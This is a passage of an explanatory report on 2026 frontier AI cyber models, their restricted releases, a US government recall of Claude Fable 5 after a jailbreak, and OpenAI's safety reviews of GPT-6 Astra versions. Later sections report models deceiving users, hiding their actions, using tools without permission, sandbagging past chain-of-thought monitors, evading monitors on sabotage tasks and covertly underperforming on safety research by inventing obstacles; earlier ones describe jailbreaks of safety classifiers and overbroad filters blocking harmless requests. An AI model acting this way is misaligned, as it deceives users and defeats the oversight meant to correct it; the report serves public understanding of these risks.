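OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks. The Decoder reported that the difference between their results on the AI Security Institute's tests of individual hacking skills was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to finish the simulated company network, again in 3 of 10 attempts. If the two models were equal, the defenders' head start had lasted weeks instead of months.

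Epoch AI showed that this comparison was misleading. The AI Security Institute had first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while Glasswing partners had a stronger one. When the institute tested the stronger version, the model completed the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Many of the older tests had also become too easy to distinguish Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. On the harder tests, Mythos Preview was well ahead at writing exploits.

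By September at the latest, when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI had reached the capability level that worried Anthropic. That was about five months after the Mythos announcement, slightly sooner than Anthropic had forecast. But OpenAI also restricted the most dangerous functions to vetted defenders, and a rival's restricted release does not by itself end defenders' head start. They lose it when attackers can use such a model freely, through stolen access, a reliable jailbreak or published weights.

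#### Attacks so far

The available counts show no surge in attacks using flaws found by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026 to AI tools and found that attackers had used 14 of them. That rate of 1.3% was about the same as for vulnerabilities in general. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that Glasswing accounted for 126 of the published flaws, with one confirmed attack. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, judged that attackers were mostly using AI to help with methods they already had.

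Among the flaws attackers exploited, the median time from publication to first confirmed attack fell to 80 days, from 120 days the year before. The cause could be AI or something else.

These figures are consistent with a successful head start, but they would look much the same if the danger had been smaller than Anthropic thought. They stop at the end of June, when few attackers could have had a model like Mythos Preview, and they leave out the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not yet made public. A better test will come when a comparable model is freely available, and the backlog gives some reason to expect trouble then.

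### Objections to the restricted release

The first partners were among the richest companies in the world, and Just Security objected that schools, hospitals and utilities had no such help. Many of them run old systems that can't be patched because no patches exist. The article predicted that they would move their data to a few large cloud companies with early access to strong models, which would make those companies even more powerful.

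Anthropic answered that repairing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects everyone who uses that system. It was also scanning open-source software itself, and the June expansion brought in companies that supply hospitals and utilities. Carlini and colleagues added that organisations without access could find hundreds of flaws with models already on sale, which agrees with Epoch AI's view that older models were good at finding them. This answer works for organisations that run current software and install updates, but it does little for a hospital with equipment that the manufacturer no longer supports.

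Others objected that a private company was deciding whom to protect. Foreign access was very limited at first, and European governments asked why an American firm should make a choice that affected their national security. Anthropic partly acknowledged this objection in its April announcement by suggesting that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

Government control might not have widened access. Just Security cites reports that the Trump administration resisted a plan to give 70 more organisations access. Anthropic later added about 150, after working closely, it said, with the US government and others. A public authority could have given its reasons and answered to voters, but a national government might have put its own country's companies first.

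Critics also suspected that Anthropic was restricting the model for commercial reasons. Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move". Understanding AI suggested that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model widely, since its annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion to $30 billion in under two months and it was already limiting customers' use at busy times. Selling to a few customers at a high price would suit a company short of computing power. Restricting access would also make it harder for rivals to learn from the model, although two of them, Google and Microsoft, were partners allowed to use it only for security work.

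None of this disproves the danger. The AI Security Institute, which had no commercial stake, found a large improvement, and so did Epoch AI. A company can hold back a model because it is dangerous and also benefit from not having to find the computers to run it. But if Anthropic had both reasons to wait, we cannot tell from the length of the delay when the model became safe to sell.

### One model under two names

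On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so apart from what the safeguards blocked, the public got a model at least as capable as the one Anthropic had withheld in April.

The safeguards rely on classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user is told. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic planned a separate programme in which selected biologists would use the model with the biology classifiers off and the cybersecurity classifiers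 on.

Refusing a request leaves a harmless user without an answer, so developers try to keep refusals rare by using narrow filters, which are easier to evade. Anthropic could use a much wider filter because it handed flagged requests to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. The filter sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, including ordinary scientific ones.

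In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no such transfer. That figure is an average across all users, and a biologist or a security engineer would have triggered the filters far more often. Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the filters would block some harmless requests at first and that the company would keep improving them after launch.

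Before release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. They found none in over 1,000 hours. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch people using them. To help catch them, it began keeping all traffic to these models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days.

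In another of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks with the classifiers on, but this result is less informative than it looks. Nobody in the test tried to get around the classifiers, and Anthropic had set them to block requests outright, whereas a real user would get an answer from the older Opus 4.8. That model is weaker at hacking but can still carry out some attacks. On one test of complete attacks, it succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5, according to scores listed by Epoch AI. Opus 4.8 has safeguards too, so these scores do not show what an attacker could get from it in practice.

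### What had changed since April

The danger had not fallen, because the new model was at least as good at hacking as the old one and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched. Partners had repaired some important software, but Anthropic did not argue that the world had become safe enough for an unrestricted Mythos, and it never made one generally available.

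Anthropic gave better safeguards as its reason for the general release, which is hard to accept without some explanation of the timing. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a model. On 2 June it wrote that it had yet to develop them. A week later it called them robust enough for general release. It is unlikely to have built and tested them in seven days, so they must have been close to ready on 2 June.

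A change in what Anthropic was willing to accept would partly explain this. The 2 June announcement described the problem as making safeguards both strong and precise, so that they stopped attackers without obstructing defenders. Fable 5's safeguards were strong by the tests available but not at all precise. Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad filters to release the model sooner. It had solved the easier problem, strength, and made the imprecision tolerable by letting Opus 4.8 answer the blocked requests. It has not said which test result, if any, settled the decision.

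Commercial conditions had changed as well. GPT-5.5 was on sale, and Anthropic expected more capable models within months. Anthropic charged $10 for every million tokens that customers sent to Fable 5 and $50 for every million it generated. Mythos Preview had cost two and a half times as much, which suggests the model had become cheaper to run. Computing power was still short, so Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra to use it until Anthropic had more capacity.

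Anthropic's safety policy also takes competition into account. According to Understanding AI, if no rival has released a model with significant capabilities, Anthropic will delay its own until it has a strong argument for going ahead or has lost its lead. Epoch AI's comparison suggests that Anthropic still led in June, at least in writing exploits, so under this rule it needed a strong argument for release, which had to rest on the safeguards. Competition probably influenced the release date, though nothing published shows that it was the deciding factor.

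The June release also narrowed what Anthropic withheld from the public. In April it had withheld the whole model, including its ability to write ordinary software or analyse a company's accounts. From June it withheld only the uses it considered dangerous, which it reserved for vetted organisations, as it still did with Mythos 5.2 in November. Defenders therefore kept their advantage after Fable 5 went on sale, as long as the filters worked. Within days of the June release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend both models.

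## How the US government recalled Fable 5 and delayed GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government began to intervene directly in the release of frontier models. On 12 June it applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic, which had released both models three days earlier, had to shut them down. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. By 9 July both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were generally available, but the two cases had started an argument about whether American developers now need permission to release their best models.

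### The recall of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, with filters against hacking. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, it received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order applied to foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

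The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. It feared that hostile groups could use a jailbreak to get past the filters. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible concern about a group linked to China, but only anonymous sources support this. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

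Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, one that unlocks a few specific behaviours. At launch, Anthropic had warned that it could not prevent every jailbreak. It argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

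Two days before the order, Amodei wrote that the government should be legally able to block dangerous deployments, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic did not object to the government having this power, but it wanted Congress to create a transparent process for using it, based on technical facts, and said the order did not meet that standard.

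Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report, a demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. If these tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could already get from other models.

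Anthropic had made much the same point on 12 June, but it was judging its own product, and officials could not have known within hours whether the jailbreak reached further than the report showed. That uncertainty could justify a short suspension while someone checked. Keeping the order in force for 18 days is harder to justify, unless officials had evidence they have not published.

### A second review of the same model

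Anthropic got the order lifted without replacing or weakening the model, by training a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

That figure covers only one known technique, which the classifier was designed to stop, so it is weak evidence about other jailbreaks. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards more broadly. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the finding supports both Anthropic's objection to the recall and the decision to end it.

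The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users found the model worse after its return, with more limits on coding and basic biology questions. Anthropic had already set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that a jailbreak might get past some of the filtering without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic believed the Amazon jailbreak had reached only this margin. Blocking that jailbreak widened the margin, which improved security but made the model less useful to legitimate users.

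Fable 5's capabilities were the same before and after the recall. The government and Anthropic reopened the safeguards part of the safety review because Anthropic had justified general release by the strength of its filters, and the jailbreak cast doubt on them. A model may therefore need a new review even without a successor.

The government also suspended Mythos 5, which is harder to explain. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity classifiers, so a jailbreak that bypasses them makes no difference to it, and its main protection was its short list of users. The order deprived defenders of Anthropic's strongest security tool for two weeks, until the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. Anthropic was still negotiating over access for its foreign partners when Fable 5 returned. The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview,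 which may have limited the harm.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic would no longer need an export licence. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models, and tell the government about malicious activity.

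Anthropic also published four promises of its own:

- Government testers will get early access to new models, and to their safeguards, when a model "materially advance[s] the capability frontier" in areas that matter to national security.
- The company will quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and let it test the new safeguards built in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
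- It will work towards a voluntary safety standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. It proposed four criteria: how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. According to Anthropic's tests, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would make it easier to judge when a jailbreak justifies a recall, though the companies drafting it have an interest in setting a high threshold.

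### The executive order of 2 June

The government recalled Fable 5 under export controls, not under the executive order that President Trump had signed ten days earlier. Executive Order 14409 asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that the relevant section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

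The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that, before the 2026 order, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the government's standards agency access to major new models before and after release. The order concentrates on cybersecurity and gives intelligence officials a larger role. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach that level. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that this gives the final say to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian regulator.

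Vinh Nguyen, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, expected defining a covered model to be the hardest part of carrying out the order, because the systems' capabilities are hard to measure. The tests are also secret. According to the think tank IAPS, officials may share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, so a company might learn its model's results while its customers and competitors do not.

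The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The first question in De Mooy's (2026) *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* is what makes a model "covered". The campaign group Protect Democracy had requested information about the framework and sued in September to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

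### GPT-5.6, released after government approval

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day the government allowed Mythos 5 to return. The series has three models: Sol, the strongest; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that only a small group of trusted partners could use the models at first, at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day.

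Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. But *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) describes a report by The Information that Altman told staff the government was "approving access customer by customer". *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, another DeepLearning.AI article, also reported that the government chose the users. Choosing users would go beyond examining the model before release.

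OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical for cybersecurity under its own safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI said it was releasing Sol in stages partly because such tests can't capture every way people might use a model. Altman's remark suggests that OpenAI would have released Sol at once despite this uncertainty if the government had not asked it to wait.

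OpenAI intended the preview to show whether its filters let people do normal work. A small group of trusted customers can help by reporting harmless requests that the filters block. They are less useful for finding out whether criminals could defeat the filters, since trusted customers have little reason to try. To test that, OpenAI relied on automated attacks and on paid outside testers, whose work continued during the preview.

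The request also delayed Terra, which OpenAI said performed about as well as GPT-5.5, a model the public could already use. Delaying Terra therefore did little to keep new abilities from attackers, unless Terra had strengths that OpenAI's general comparison did not reflect.

On 7 July the administration approved a wider release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI expanded the preview worldwide and released all three models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement. The prices it had set in June were:

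| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5.00 | $30 |
| Terra | $2.50 | $15 |
| Luna | $1.00 | $6 |

Statement's *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 After US Security Review* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department approved the launch after more testing under the new framework. But the administration did not finish that framework until August, so officials must have made at least some of the decisions case by case. OpenAI said it accepted the delay as a short-term step and did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

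### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, argued that the administration had created a licensing system in practice. Adam Conner heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and had already made the argument at more length in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

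Conner accepts that no single step created a licence. He thinks the steps together amount to one, because the government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early and approves its general release. The Fable 5 order showed other companies what might happen if they refused a request. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 and waited for approval before releasing it widely.

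The administration describes its actions differently. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and no company has to submit a model. By the administration's account, the government imposed the Fable 5 controls to address one security problem, which Lutnick said it had spent two weeks working on with Anthropic. OpenAI then agreed to a request, as companies often do when a government raises a security concern.

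The administration is right that neither company needed advance permission under the order. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 without a licence, and the government acted only afterwards. But Anthropic then needed an export licence to serve foreigners, and because it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, it couldn't serve anyone without one. If Politico's report is correct, Anthropic refused a voluntary request and then received a compulsory order. After that, a developer with a similar model had good reason to treat the next request as compulsory.

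Conner's description therefore fits the most capable models better than the administration's does. We cannot tell how far it applies to other models, because the framework is secret and these are only two cases. In June, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had already asked whether the government would use early access to impose "soft mandates" on developers.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to use the order to create a permit system, since the order cites no law authorizing one. But export controls have their own legal basis, so the government could recall Fable 5 without relying on the order. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the government lifted the controls so soon that a court could not easily have ruled on them first.

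Conner allows that the government's action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries about what a president could do with such an unwritten power. An administration could give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay a company it disliked while approving a competitor. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to public disclosure and court review.

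The Institute for Law & AI also wants a federal law, but takes no position on whether the recall was wise. It complains that the danger seems to have caught the government by surprise, leaving it to improvise a heavy-handed response. The forecasting company Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions themselves could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. A published standard would reduce the uncertainty but not these risks, since Chinese companies could keep releasing models while American ones waited.

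### Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit

In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On 30 November he proposed principles for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a halt to development as neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

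The business writer Michael Parekh summarises the proposal in *AI* (2026). The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would have five parts:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess each frontier model when it starts training it and when it starts using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Outside testing.** The government or licensed testers could block a release or stop internal training.
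- **Resident evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- **A waiting period.** A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one until perhaps 60 to 90 days had passed.
- **Capability thresholds.** A company could not train or deploy a model above a set level of ability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

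The waiting period concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building better ones. If each new model immediately speeds up work on its successor, people may have too little time to find a model's faults before it influences the next one. Unlike ordinary staged release, which controls which customers can use a model, this rule would control the developer's own use of it.

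Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company may use it for safety and security work but not for research into making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and delayed the main stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

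OpenAI supported the call for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). But Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of regulatory capture, as Amodei acknowledged in September. Regulatory capture means that companies get rules that serve their own interests, often by making it costly for smaller rivals to compete.

The charge is partly fair when applied to the testing rules. A company approaching the frontier would have to pay for outside tests and admit resident evaluators, while Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators and could adapt more easily. But small companies far from the frontier would be exempt. The waiting period would probably hurt the leading company most, because rivals could catch up while it held back its best model. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months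 apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of a lead.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objected, by contrast, that the delay is far too short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver should stop rather than slow down. Häggström supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Anthropic's 14-day wait would then add only 84 days. The proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days, which could make a real difference to safety research but would not satisfy someone who thinks development should stop.

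### Which successors the schemes cover

Most of these schemes cover only successors that someone judges to be important enough:

| Scheme | Successors covered |
|---|---|
| June executive order | Models that the NSA designates for their hacking ability |
| Anthropic's promise of early government access | Models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security |
| Amodei's proposed risk assessments | Every frontier model from a company under the law |
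| Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait | Frontier models that are significantly more capable |
| Anthropic's own 14-day wait | Models that advance the frontier of capabilities |

The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 applied only to the models concerned and set no public rule for their successors.

Which models the executive order covers also depends on whether the NSA keeps its threshold fixed. If it does, almost every new model might eventually be covered as hacking ability spreads, including small and cheap ones. If the NSA raises the threshold as models improve, the order would cover only the strongest models of the day. In either case, a successor that became more dangerous in biology but not in hacking could fall outside the order.

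A developer can't know whether a successor is significantly more capable without testing it. Even the selective schemes therefore require some capability tests on every successor before a developer or official can decide whether it needs the rest of the review. Anthropic's two commitments leave that decision to Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to call a new model a small improvement.

A rule of this kind could also miss a series of small steps, as with the sizes of GPT-2, if a developer compares each model only with the one before it. Comparing each model with the last one that received a full review would catch the accumulated change.

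## Why GPT-6.1 Astra was withheld and GPT-6.2 Astra released

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI released one version of its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, cancelled the next, GPT-6.1 Astra, and released the one after that, GPT-6.2 Astra. The names suggest small steps, but OpenAI still tested GPT-6.1 Astra, and the results led it to cancel the release. If it had relied on the safety review it had just finished for GPT-6 Astra, it could have released GPT-6.1 Astra without seeing those results.

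### Three versions in eleven weeks

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had rated the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. (From GPT-6 onwards, Sol is the name of a cheaper model below Astra.) GPT-6 Astra stayed at High in biology and chemistry but rose to Critical in cybersecurity.

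Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing that uses known flaws in Chrome. OpenAI worried that some of those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws published more recently. While working on them, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

Most of the behaviour OpenAI measured also improved. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an AI agent that reads it. OpenAI reported that resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about 38 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000.

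The main decline was in how well OpenAI could monitor the model. Its monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Forkast reports that a score for how well the model can control this reasoning rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. It could also sometimes evade them on sabotage tasks. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the news site Transformer that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that this kind of monitoring had no good substitute.

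OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People expected a major improvement, especially in tasks the model carries out without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar, it tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task, and it used outside tools and services without permission.

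These faults are worse together. If an agent oversteps its instructions but reports what it did, the user can undo the damage and give clearer instructions next time. If it hides what it did, the user may not find out until something breaks.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, alongside the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks and 9 percentage points higher on a science test, each at less than a third of the cost. The safety results were more mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary on OpenAI's system card, describes several ways the new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra.

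| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rating | Critical | Not published | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry rating | High | Not published | High |
| AI self-improvement rating | Below High | Not published | High |
| What improved | Hacking ability; resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection; staying within limits in OpenAI's tests | Expected gains in working without human help | Professional and scientific work; cost; protection against copying by rivals |
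| What got worse | Monitoring of written reasoning; more signs of recognising tests | Honesty about its actions; staying within instructions | Reporting of known obstacles; jailbreak resistance; monitoring in some tests; still more signs of recognising tests |
| Decision | Released 3 September, with advanced hacking functions restricted | Cancelled 28 September | Released 17 November, after OpenAI adjusted its refusals |

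The comparisons for GPT-6 Astra are with GPT-5.6 Sol, and those for GPT-6.2 Astra are with GPT-6 Astra.

### The smaller 6.1 models

OpenAI cancelled only Astra, the largest of the 6.1 models. GPT-6.1 Sol went on sale at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same prices OpenAI later charged for GPT-6.2 Sol. Jain's reported reasons concerned only Astra, so they don't explain why OpenAI found Sol acceptable.

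A third model, GPT-6.1 Terra, gives a better idea of how OpenAI judged the smaller models. On 26 October, OpenAI published Terra's results in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rather than in a separate card. The addendum still covers new tests of whether the model resists jailbreaks and prompt injection, respects warnings, and avoids attacking a forbidden target when a hacking problem is hard. It also has a section on deceiving users, one of the faults for which OpenAI had cancelled the larger model four weeks earlier.

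Terra's review was therefore between a full review and a change-only review. OpenAI presented it as a supplement to Astra's but did not assume that Terra would behave like Astra. If OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 Sol the same way, it most likely released Sol because Sol passed tests the larger model had failed. OpenAI may also have accepted more risk from a weaker model, since the same fault does less harm in a less capable agent.

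### The argument for inheriting a review

The argument for letting a model inherit its predecessor's safety review is that a slightly more capable model can do only slightly more harm. Most of the old review should then still hold, and the developer can use its limited testing time on whatever is new.

GPT-6.2 Astra provides some support for this. It had the same ratings as GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and OpenAI found that the two models behaved similarly on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model does what its developer and users intend). Copying those parts of the September review into November's would have saved a lot of effort and been mostly accurate.

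Some people have similarly argued that few new models advance the frontier by much, so most have little need for a staged release. For these models, a restricted stage may add nothing if the developer already runs tests that bring out dangerous abilities, leaves a margin for abilities the tests underestimate, has strong defences against jailbreaks, and monitors effectively for misuse.

This version applies only while models are well short of dangerous capabilities, because once they are closer, even a small advance might make catastrophic misuse possible. It also assumes that developers do the other work well, and its proponents doubted that any developer did.

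By September, Astra no longer met the first condition. OpenAI had rated it Critical in cybersecurity, so by the same argument, its successors would call for more caution. The argument also concerns misuse by outsiders, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of things the model did without being asked.

### What changed between versions

#### Honesty and scope

Under the inheritance argument, risk rises with capability. GPT-6.1 Astra may well have been more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but Jain's explanation for withholding it concerned its behaviour. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Carrying that result over to GPT-6.1 Astra would have given it a good mark in one of the two areas where it failed.

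OpenAI's plans after the cancellation suggest why a small step can change behaviour so much. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the company would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the safety problems. A base model comes from the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Later stages shape how it follows instructions and carries out tasks. OpenAI evidently thought it could correct the faults without training a new base model. If it was right, two models with the same base and similar abilities can differ a lot in honesty, depending on their later training.

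#### The new self-improvement rating

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that it rated High in AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI set that threshold at a model that helps as much as giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

OpenAI attaches extra safeguards to a rating, so a developer needs to know when a model crosses a threshold, even if the underlying change is small. The change may have been small in this case, because the threshold divides a continuous scale and GPT-6 Astra may have been just below it. The closer a predecessor was to a threshold, the less we can infer from its rating about the next model.

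General benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing for a specific capability. Newsroom America reported that GPT-6.2 Sol came within 0.5 points of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding test, at about a fifth of the cost, but OpenAI rated Astra High in self-improvement and Sol below High. Someone who knew only the coding scores would probably have expected the same rating for both.

#### Jailbreaks

OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra with new methods for resisting jailbreaks and called it much more robust than its predecessors. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were both less resistant. OpenAI noticed and changed the threshold at which the models refuse high-risk requests, which according to Mowshowitz partly solved the problem.

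This is the clearest practical benefit of repeating the tests. If OpenAI had relied on September's results, it would have sold two models with Critical hacking ability and weaker defences than it believed. Jailbreak tests are also fairly easy to repeat because OpenAI has automated much of the work.

#### Worse work on safety research

Even a new review does not catch every change. On 4 November, two months after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that the model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

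To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's lower safety score was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which sometimes involved, for example, teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

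A change-only review could hardly have caught this, because nobody had deliberately changed how the model treated safety research. A full review would have caught it only if somebody had thought to compare the two descriptions. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, but people working with the model noticed it. Some faults will probably appear only in use, which is a reason for releasing a model first to a small group of users who can recognise good work.

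#### Disagreement between testers

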